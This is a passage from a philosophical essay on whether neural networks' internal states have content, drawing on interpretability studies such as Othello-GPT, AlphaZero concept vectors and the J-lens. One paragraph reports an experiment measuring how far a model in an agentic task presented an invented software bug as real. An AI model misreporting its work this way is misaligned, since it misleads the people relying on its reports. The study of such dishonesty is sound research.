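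Interventions can show that a state helps to cause behaviour, but Egan and Schweizer already accept that vehicles have effects. To separate their views from realism, an experiment would have to change a state's content while leaving the vehicle and everything that affects it unchanged, which no change to a network's activations does.

Evidence could make realism more or less attractive. Suppose that treating one of a network's states as about cows explained its errors, its behaviour in new places and its later learning, while treating the state as about grass explained none of them. It would then be odd to call the content mainly a matter of convenience. If "cow" and "grass" each worked well for different purposes, Egan's view would look better. But Egan could accommodate either result, because the mathematical function and the facts about the environment are enough to predict the behaviour.

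Searle's view is even harder to test by behaviour, since he stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. Dennett's view makes the clearer prediction that a system has beliefs only if attributing beliefs to it reliably predicts what it does.

### Language models

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models have only derived intentionality, and therefore cannot be morally responsible for what they produce. He compares them to a thermometer that reads 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but not made a mistake, because the number means something only to people. Similarly, he argues, models learn statistical patterns in text, and training does not reward understanding or truth. He adds that models with cameras or microphones are no real exception, because they often rely on text and describe things that are not there.

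The appeal to training does not show that a model represents only text, because keeping track of the world might be a good way to predict text about it, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out. Describing something that isn't there is also weak evidence against content, since only a state with content can misrepresent. Keshet's conclusion follows more easily from his definition, which says a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is meaningful *for* the system that has it. This is more demanding than original intentionality as defined here. A cell that detects edges would probably fail the test too, though many philosophers think such cells represent edges without anyone's interpretation.

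Simon Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein defend the opposite view of representation in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that language models satisfy five conditions taken from leading theories: internal states must carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. But the evidence comes from different experiments on different models. The results about the structure of colours, for example, don't come from the model that learned modular addition. If representation requires all five conditions, researchers would need to find one state that meets them all for the same content. Even then, Egan could accept the findings and treat the content as a gloss.

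Beliefs and desires require more, because they should lead to reasonably stable behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 played games about sharing money. After playing the person who accepts or rejects an offer, GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers, which looks a little like learning from another player's position. But small changes to a prompt could make such models behave very differently, so it is hard to attribute any lasting goal to them. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goals, or perhaps one goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variety. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive, though their verdict covers only models from 2024 and earlier.

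In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks these debates start in the wrong place if the question is whether a model's *words* mean anything. He argues that a model trained only to predict text probably fails the conditions that teleosemanticists set for mental content. He also finds it odd that further training on human preferences should change this, since models produced impressive text before it. But people often use words successfully without having done anything to give them their meanings.

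Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who can recognise the named person and add information about them, from its consumers, who rely on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have absorbed the information that goes with a name and can use it flexibly, but they depend on people to keep the name connected to its bearer. If a model writes that Aristotle taught Plato, the sentence is about Aristotle and is false, even if nobody reads it.

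Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the naming practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement. He therefore needs another way to explain why "bank" means a riverside in one answer and a business in the next. One possibility he mentions is that the rest of the conversation determines which meaning applies.

Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory, which requires no such intention, to words. On her view, people keep using a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers, and a new use inherits the word's function if that history helps to explain it. An ant that happens to trace "Nero" in the sand has not referred to Nero, because the history of the name doesn't explain the ant's path. Grindrod argues that a language model is different, because training makes it sensitive to the conditions in which people use each word. He doesn't think this is true of a program that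 picks each word by looking only at the one before. This distinction seems too sharp, because that program also writes "Nero" only because people did. If the history of a word is enough, even very simple programs may use words meaningfully.

Grindrod's proposal doesn't require the man in the Chinese Room to understand Chinese. His answers might mean what they ordinarily mean in Chinese, whatever is going on in his head. The same is true of someone who reads French aloud phonetically, an example Goldstein and Levinstein use to distinguish what a model's output means from whether the model has beliefs. Public language can therefore give a model's word "Berlin" a meaning even if the activations that led to it are not about Berlin. But it gives no content to the states of DINO, which produces no words.

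## Evidence from networks that have no words

Experiments can show what information a network's states carry and what the network does with it, but they cannot settle whether content belongs to the network or to its interpreters. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned three widely accepted conditions on representation into experiments. These conditions closely match Millière and Buckner's, and they apply equally to networks that process photographs, mazes or board games.

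### Three tests

Harding divides a network at some layer. The part before the layer turns an input into a pattern of activations, and the part after it turns the pattern into an output. The researcher also specifies a task and a measure of how good each output is. Suppose the task is to recognise ski resorts, and the question is whether a pattern represents snow.

| Condition | Experiment | Supporting result |
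|---|---|---|
| The pattern carries information about snow | Train a probe to read snow off the pattern | The probe succeeds with new photographs |
| The network uses that information | Remove the information and leave everything else alone | The output gets worse in the expected way |
| The pattern can misrepresent snow | Take a photograph the network gets wrong and correct the information | The output improves in the expected way |

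The probe's average loss on new photographs gives a lower limit on how much information the pattern carries about snow. The loss, measured in bits, cannot be smaller than the uncertainty about snow that remains once the pattern is known. If half the photographs show snow, the uncertainty is one bit before the pattern is known, so a loss of 0.2 bits means the pattern carries at least 0.8 bits of information about snow.

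The condition "in the expected way" matters because almost any damage makes a network perform worse. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information that the subject is singular should bring the two close to 50 per cent each. If the model switched to "was" and "were" in the same proportions, it might score worse, but it would still be distinguishing singular from plural.

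Removing information about one property without affecting others is harder, because one pattern carries information about many properties. Removing information about snow might also remove information about brightness. Harding proposes training probes for other properties and checking that their outputs hardly change, but nobody can check every property.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same conditions to a small network that compares pairs of items, such as faces. Part of the network registers whether two faces have the same expression, and later parts use the result. In one case that part is in its "same" state although the inputs differ, and the network gives the wrong answer. We can naturally describe this as a misrepresentation that helps explain the wrong answer.

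Yetman objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. This points to a real limit, because whether the cow network's response to a camel on grass needs correcting depends on the task, which the researcher chooses. The tests therefore do not solve the disjunction problem, and Harding does not claim that they do. Yetman also leaves misrepresentation out of his own criteria. This objection has less force, because a state that could not be incorrect would have no content as defined here.

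### The limits of probes

Information can be present in a form that is hard to use. Baker and colleagues give the example of signals leaving the retina, which carry information about what object a person is looking at. A weighted sum of these signals cannot extract that information, and the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. A powerful enough probe could extract it too, but then the probe would be doing the recognising.

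Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and often check them with a method that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. They give each kind of input a random label and train a second probe of the same sort on those labels. If the second probe succeeds, that sort of probe can memorise labels, so the first probe's success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

A simple probe can find information that the network ignores. Suppose a unit is active whenever a photograph shows snow, but all its outgoing connections have a weight of zero. A probe can detect snow perfectly from the unit's activation, but changing that activation will never change the network's output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that this could easily happen. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, some weighted sum will probably match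 some simple fact about the world by chance.

Interventions have a weakness too. Harding observes that using activations from another run, as in the experiment that turned "Berlin" into "Paris", tests a claim about representation only if those activations correctly represent that run's input, which is part of what the researchers want to find out.

### Detectors in image networks

Williams and colleagues write that early studies of image networks seemed to find single units for attributes such as red or a vertical edge. David Bau and colleagues (2020) tested what such units do in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They compared the activity of the 512 units in one layer with maps of what each photograph showed. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountain tops, houses and treetops. Silencing these four reduced the network's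 accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Silencing the twenty most important units reduced it to 53.5 per cent. When the researchers silenced the other 492 instead, accuracy was still 77.7 per cent.

This is good evidence of use, and nobody had told the network to look for snow. But silencing a unit removes whatever it responds to, which might be smooth white texture rather than snow. Photographs of white beaches would help to separate the two. Suppose the snow unit responds strongly to a beach and the network answers "ski resort", but turning the unit down restores the right answer. That case would pass Harding's test for misrepresentation. A defender of Neander's theory could still say that the unit correctly detected white texture and that the error came later.

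Other units don't fit any single label. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) described one in an image network that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. If the unit has content, that content is an odd disjunction. Many researchers now think that networks store features as nearly perpendicular directions in activation space, which lets a layer hold more features than it has units. On this view, the unit would contribute to a cat direction and a car direction without standing for either.

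Methods for finding these directions give finer or coarser features depending on the researchers' settings. One setting might give a single direction for snow, and another might give separate directions for snow on roofs and snow on slopes. Williams and colleagues argue that there need not be one true division, since biologists also study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is real. If they are right, a network may have no definite list of contents, even if each proposed content either passes or fails Harding's tests.

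### Grid-like units in navigation agents

A rat's brain contains grid cells, each of which fires when the rat is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The activity of one grid cell is not enough to determine the rat's position, but the combined activity of several can be. Suppose that along a 12-metre corridor one group of cells repeats its activity every 3 metres and another every 4. When the rat is at 7 metres, the first group is 1 metre into its cycle, which also happens at 1, 4 and 10 metres. The second group is 3 metres into its cycle, which also happens at 3 and 11 metres. The only position that matches the activity of both groups is 7 metres.

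Andrea Banino and colleagues (2018) trained a network to track a simulated rat's position from its speed and turning alone, by reproducing the activity that place cells and cells sensitive to head direction would have had. About a quarter of the units in one layer (129 of 512) developed grid-like activity, which the researchers had not trained them to produce. They then built the network into an agent that learned to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent took new shortcuts when they opened, and silencing its most grid-like units harmed its performance more than silencing other units did. So the units carried information about position, and the agent apparently used it.

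Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) trained thousands of similar networks with different designs. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether they did depended on details such as how the researchers had encoded the place cells that the networks had to reproduce. This undermines the suggestion that any system that learns to navigate will develop a grid code, and so weakens a popular explanation of why rats have one. The grid-like units in Banino's agent may still represent position, since different internal codes can carry the same content, and the networks without such units also produced accurate outputs.

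The training is more of a problem, because Banino's network had to reproduce the activity of place cells, which already encoded position. Li and colleagues mention another study, by Erik Wijmans and colleagues (2023), that avoids this problem. Its agents were blind and sensed only their own movement. They learned by trial and error to reach a given point in buildings they had never been in, and succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers could reconstruct rough floor plans from the agents' memory, although the agents had not been trained to produce them.

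### Othello-GPT

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network, Othello-GPT, that learned only from lists of moves, without seeing a board or receiving any rules. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The network was the same type as a language model, with 8 layers of 512 dimensions, and it was trained to predict a legal next move. In the main version, the training games consisted of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn.

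The trained network almost never predicted an illegal move. Using a probe with one hidden layer, the researchers read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. They then changed the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on one square, and checked whether the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the change in activations.

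They did the same with boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised what follows such positions, since they never occur. This is among the clearest evidence in interpretability research that a network uses its internal states, and the match between those states and the board meets much of the standard for an exploited correspondence.

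A linear probe did badly at first, with errors of around 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traces this to the probe's labels, which classed each disc as black or white. When the later study instead asked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe worked very well, and adding a simple vector was enough to flip a disc. This makes sense, because which moves are legal depends on whose discs they are. The result also shows that a probe can mislead researchers when they use it to look for their own categories.

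Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' states to the board without supervision. They also found that the models had learned very similar features.

Other evidence suggests that models of this kind rely on less than the whole board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several types of network on Othello games and then gave them small new tasks. In each task, every possible board had a random label, 0 or 1, and the network had to learn the labels from a few examples. A network that represents the whole board should give two sequences of moves the same label if they lead to the same board. Most types did this more often after training on Othello than an untrained network did, but the transformer,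 the type Othello-GPT belongs to, did not. It scored 0.703 after training, compared with 0.708 for an untrained network, where 1 is perfect.

When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, many of the drawings were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, so perhaps the networks' states are about something like "a board on which these moves are legal". But a disc that makes no difference to the next move may matter several moves later, which is a reason to keep track of it, and the original probe found nearly every disc. The two results are also compatible. A network might use the board to choose legal moves but take a shortcut that ignores the board when it learns an unrelated task from a few examples. Harding's notion of use allows for this because it is relative to a task, which is the feature Yetman dislikes.

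### Chess concepts without names

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses these results to look ahead. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained probes on the network to detect chess concepts that people already use, such as which side has more valuable pieces, and found many of them. But a probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that researchers can already label.

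Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that chess players lack. For many positions, they compared the network's activations along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along a line that it had considered and rejected. They then searched for a vector that gives the preferred line the higher score each time. Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations are as follows:

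| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Position 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 3) |

The vector (1, 0) works because it scores the lines 3 against 1 and 4 against 2. The vector (1, −1) also works, with scores of 2 against 0 and 2 against −1. The researchers favoured vectors with few non-zero numbers, so they would prefer (1, 0) here.

Next they tested whether each vector was teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that scored highly on the vector, and kept the vector only if the weaker version then played more like AlphaZero in other positions of the same kind. They also discarded vectors that they could reconstruct just as well from the network's activations on human games. Finally they gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining vectors, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles.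 The researchers never named or defined what the puzzles had in common. All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

Did these concepts exist before anyone isolated them? The vector (1, 0) existed only in the sense that every direction in a space exists, and the researchers chose to prefer vectors with few non-zero numbers. On Egan's view, "AlphaZero has a concept here" is a gloss that suits the researchers' interest in teaching people. But AlphaZero had been choosing these moves all along, and the weaker version improved without any human understanding what it was learning. AlphaZero's weights did not change when the researchers found the vector or when the grandmasters learned from it, so whatever regularity explains the moves was already there. Dennett would require nothing more for the concepts to have existed.

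The claim that the regularity had content goes further. AlphaZero is a better candidate than the cow network because its training depended on who won its games, not on anyone's labels. If, for example, a state helps it recognise positions in which a slow sacrifice works, then the state can misrepresent a position in which the sacrifice loses. Harding's tests could support this claim. Pushing the activations along the vector should make AlphaZero favour such sacrifices without changing unrelated choices, and correcting the vector's score should prevent some of the losses in games where the sacrifice was a mistake. Even if the vector passes these tests, it may mix several ideas that happened to occur together in the chosen positions.

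The grandmasters' learning shows that the puzzles share something a person can learn from examples, but it is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned the same concept as AlphaZero. Someone who studies a few dozen puzzles could learn any rule that fits them, or may just become more willing to play the strange moves that AlphaZero tends to play. Four players are also too few to rule out the effect of practice. The comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero is more informative because the researchers could also train copies of it on other positions.

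Chess players have no name for the idea, but coining one would change nothing in AlphaZero. The study counts against the view that a chess idea needs a word before anyone can learn it or act on it, but not against Davidson's view, because the grandmasters already had a language.

### What counts as a world model

Researchers often describe results like these by saying that a network has learned a "world model", and they mean different things by it. Li and colleagues propose a definition based on a network's internal states. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the input is a camera picture, and the output is a set of commands to the motors. The network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal state gives a simplified version of the world, such as the robot's place on a floor plan. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

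- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly off the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read it off the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines at least some aspect of what the network does.

The condition on learning may exclude even a language model's map of places. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so Li and colleagues say more work is needed before anyone can call the model's map learned.

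Othello-GPT fits this definition well, because different boards can allow the same moves and editing its representation of the board changed its predictions. Banino's network fits less well. Its representation of position was not emergent, because position was easy to read off the place cells in its output, although the grid pattern was a surprise. DINO's clusters of cats might count as learned and emergent, but it is unclear what they would cause.

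The definition does not require the network to simulate the effects of its possible actions, though many researchers consider such simulation the point of a world model. Accuracy is not part of the definition either. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, and Li and colleagues see no use in saying that the program has a model of the game.

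Vafa and colleagues use a different standard. They define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. A network has learned the world model if it relies on those states when it generalises from a few examples. This standard concerns how the network learns rather than what a probe can find inside it, and a network could meet either standard and fail the other. Whether meeting either one amounts to understanding the world is a separate question.

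### Orbits without gravity

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which each planet orbited its sun according to Newton's laws. The network received only lists of positions and had to predict the next ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

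The researchers then retrained it to predict the force on each planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. They also retrained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that described its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, it found Newton's law every time.

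A network can predict the motion of planets extremely well without generalising as if it knew about gravity. This is strong evidence that we can't infer a particular content from good predictions, but it isn't evidence that the network's states have no content. Kepler described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them, and his thoughts were still about planets. Similarly, the network might represent the positions of planets or the shapes of their orbits without representing forces.

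Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the experiment's design caused part of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, which started with a random vector. Neighbouring bins were therefore as unrelated as distant ones until training connected them. In the trained network, the best linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such a poor map makes it hard to work out a force that depends on distance.

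Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, using the coordinates themselves instead of bins and adding noise to make the networks less sensitive to their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately.

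Most of this evidence comes from probes, so it supports Harding's condition on information but not her condition on use. The Newtonian result may also be less surprising than it seems. If one coordinate of a planet goes from 10 to 12 and then to 13, the steps are 2 and 1, so the change between them is −1. Over short intervals, this change is proportional to the force in that direction. When a network receives 10 and 12 and correctly predicts 13, the force can therefore be recovered from a simple sum of its inputs and output. This doesn't explain how the probe recovered the overall strength of the force, which is not such a sum. To show that the network uses the force, researchers would have to change it inside the network and see whether the predicted path changes to match. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the retraining test that the original network failed.

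Work on proteins has led to a similar conclusion. ESM-2 is a network trained to fill in missing parts of the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. Its activity reveals which parts of a chain will touch when the protein folds, although its training data includes no folded structures. Zhidian Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the network often needs only short stretches of the chain around the two parts to predict that they will touch. This suggests that it has stored many pairs of fragments that tend to touch, rather than learned the physics of folding. Its states may still be about these contacts, which biologists care about, even if the way it predicts them doesn't explain why the parts touch.

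## What a language model represents before it produces words

AlphaZero produces no words, so its states can't be preparations for words. A language model produces almost only words, so its states could be. When a state in its middle layers helps to produce the answer "Paris", the state may be about the city, or it may only prepare the word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in models made by the AI company Anthropic. They looked for states that tend to make a model say a particular word at some point, then changed those states to see what else depended on them.

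### The Jacobian lens

For each token of a text, a language model keeps a state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a matrix, W_U, to score how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. A method called the logit lens applies W_U to states from earlier layers. The results are often unreadable because the later layers have not yet transformed those states.

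The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, first estimates what the later layers would usually do to a state:

1. Choose a layer and a position in a text. Calculate how much a tiny change in each number of the state there would change each number of the final state, at that position and at later ones. This grid of rates of change is a Jacobian.
2. Repeat this for many positions in 1,000 texts and average the grids.
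3. Multiply the state by the average grid and then by W_U, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and position t, and E is the average over texts, over positions t, and over positions t′ at or after t. "Norm" rescales the state as the model does before its last step, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

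The averaging matters because a state may promote a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Suppose that a state is (2, 1), that W_U simply reads the first number of the final state as the score for "web" and the second as the score for "spider", and that there are only two texts. Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are:

| | Rows of the grid | Score for "web" | Score for "spider" |
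|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Text B | (0, 0) and (1, 3) | 0 | 5 |
| Average | (1, 0) and (1, 2) | 2 | 4 |

In text A the state favours "web", but on average it favours "spider". A word's *J-lens vector* is the direction that most increases the word's score. For "spider" it is (1, 2), the second row of the average grid.

A real vocabulary has more tokens than the state has dimensions, so with enough J-lens vectors one could probably build any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore reserve the name *J-space* for states that one can build from a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, by addition alone. Any state then splits into the closest such combination, which is its part in J-space, and a remainder.

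### Swapping a spider for an ant

One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens ranked it highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the state, changing nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

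They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unspoken intermediate step, and picked each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping intermediate concepts, such as the animal, took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer. If the "spider" vector just contained a little of the "8" vector, so that swapping animals replaced one answer with another, both swaps should work at the same depth.

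A single swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, the model answered each for China. Such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had hardly detected the original concept.

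The researchers tested whether these results depend on J-space or would hold for any state that carries the same information. They found the state for an unspoken intermediate such as China without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over many prompts that implied it. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in this average lay in J-space. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from influencing J-space in later layers, swapping it changed the answer as expected on only 6 per cent.

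### What survives without J-space

After a correction for chance, J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity in any layer. It has hardly any recognisable content in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly reflects the next token. Variance is a poor measure of how much a model represents, because the size of a variation need not match its effect. A better guide is what the model can still do when researchers suppress J-space.

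Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. When they did this across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could hardly answer any question that needed an unspoken intermediate step. It still wrote fluently, and it was nearly as good as before at judging the sentiment of a text, finding an answer in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. It got much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets, falling well below the normal level of Haiku 4.5. It did better on mathematical word problems if it could write out its steps, presumably because it then didn't have to hold them in J-space.

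Another experiment swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a question about a passage in Spanish. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to, and still detected an inserted French sentence. The lens had shown the language's name about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task.

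Sometimes the model uses information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it must track how many characters the current line contains. It broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. Swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens. The same swap then changed the answer from 46 to 65, and changed the answer to a question about the number's first letter from F to S.

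This character count is a better candidate for content without words than anything in J-space. If the count is too low, the line will run over, so it can be wrong in a clear sense. The model may have to convert the count into a different form before it can output the number, as someone who catches a ball would have to convert their sense of its speed before describing it.

### What the lens can miss

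The basic lens has one vector per token, so it can find only concepts that have single-token names. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model will read, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. More diffuse concepts may not show up in any recognisable form. Gurnee and colleagues describe ways to extend the lens to longer phrases, but think these need improvement. They suspect that the single-token limit explains some of the failed swaps, because the model's representation of a concept may not line up with the vector for any one token.

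A list of tokens also doesn't show how the tokens are related. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model represents a spider as having eight legs or represents the three concepts separately. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these reflect noise or content they can't recognise. They also can't tell whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there.

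The method finds states by their effects on words, so the states it finds will be ones that have names. It therefore can't show that a model represents only what it can express in words.

### A disposition to speak or a step in reasoning

On what we might call the *verbal reading*, the "spider" state has its content only because it disposes the model to say "spider". The researchers identify the state by this disposition, and nothing else about it seems to connect it with spiders in particular. The state would then occur before the model produces the word, but its content would still depend on language. On the *inferential reading*, the state is about spiders because of its role in the inference from webs to eight legs, and its tendency to produce the word is one effect among many.

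Some good evidence supports the verbal reading. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 on what to say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it, without any interruption, on tasks where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. So changing what a model would say if asked to reflect can also change how it acts without being asked. The inferential reading can explain this too, if speech and silent reasoning use the same states.

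Some states are plainly better interpreted as representing words. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight". When the researchers replaced the vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". A plan for a rhyme has to be about a word, because rhyme depends on how words sound.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, give a reason to doubt that all the states are like this. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of a *global workspace*, on which a small part of the brain's information becomes available to many processes at once. They identify this availability with consciousness, but their account of verbal report doesn't depend on that claim. On their theory, people can report what is in the workspace because speech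 is one of the processes that receive it. Being reportable is then a sign that information is widely available, not the source of its content. The J-lens may likewise detect states through only one of their many effects.

To separate a concept from the tendency to name it, Gurnee's team gave a model a passage about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier layers hardly affected the model's answers when it was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. If the early state were just a tendency to say "France", removing it should have made that mistake rarer, so the model apparently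 needs the early state to identify which country to avoid.

This is the best evidence so far for the inferential reading, but a compromise is still possible: the early state might be a silent word that the model reasons with, as a person might think "France, so not France" before answering. Dehaene and Naccache find it intriguing that a few J-lens vectors tend to stand out strongly from the rest, because they would expect this of a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other.

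To decide between the readings, researchers would have to separate the two effects more completely. They could look for a change to the "spider" state that stops it from promoting any name for spiders in any language, and see whether the model still infers eight legs from webs. If it does, the state's content can't consist in a disposition to name spiders. If every change that removes the disposition also destroys the inference, the verbal reading becomes more plausible. Even clear evidence for the inferential reading would show only that the content comes before the utterance. The model learned to make such inferences from text, so there would still be the vector grounding problem of what connects its states with real spiders.

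### The same state in several languages

A state that plays the same role when no English is involved is unlikely to be an unspoken English word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They found features (directions in activation space) for smallness, opposites and largeness that were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model answered with a synonym in each language.

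When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" here.

That may give too much weight to the labels. The lens labels a state with the tokens it promotes on average. If most of the texts in the average are in English, a state that concerns large size in any language would tend to get an English label. In the Chinese prompt, the "big" state led to a Chinese word, so its effect there doesn't match its label. But shared features don't show that the content is fully independent of language. They could reflect similarities in how people use words for "small", which a model can learn from text in several languages.

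### Reasoning without choosing words

Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps. To write these steps, the model has to choose one token at a time, and each token becomes the next input. Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's final state directly back in as the next input without turning it into a token, and the model returns to words only for the answer.

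The researchers tested Coconut with GPT-2, a small and old model. On a logic task that required searching through a network of made-up facts, Coconut got 97.0 per cent of the answers right, compared with 77.5 per cent for a version that wrote out its steps. On school mathematics problems, Coconut did worse, getting 34.1 per cent right compared with 42.9 per cent for the version that wrote out its steps.

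For a problem that required multiplying 3 by 3 by 60, the researchers applied the output matrix to the first of these wordless states. The output gave high probability to both "180" and "9", the products of starting with 3 × 60 and with 3 × 3. In a written step, the model would have had to choose one. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025) later proved that such states can be an advantage, because they let a two-layer network determine whether a route exists between two points by following all the routes at once.

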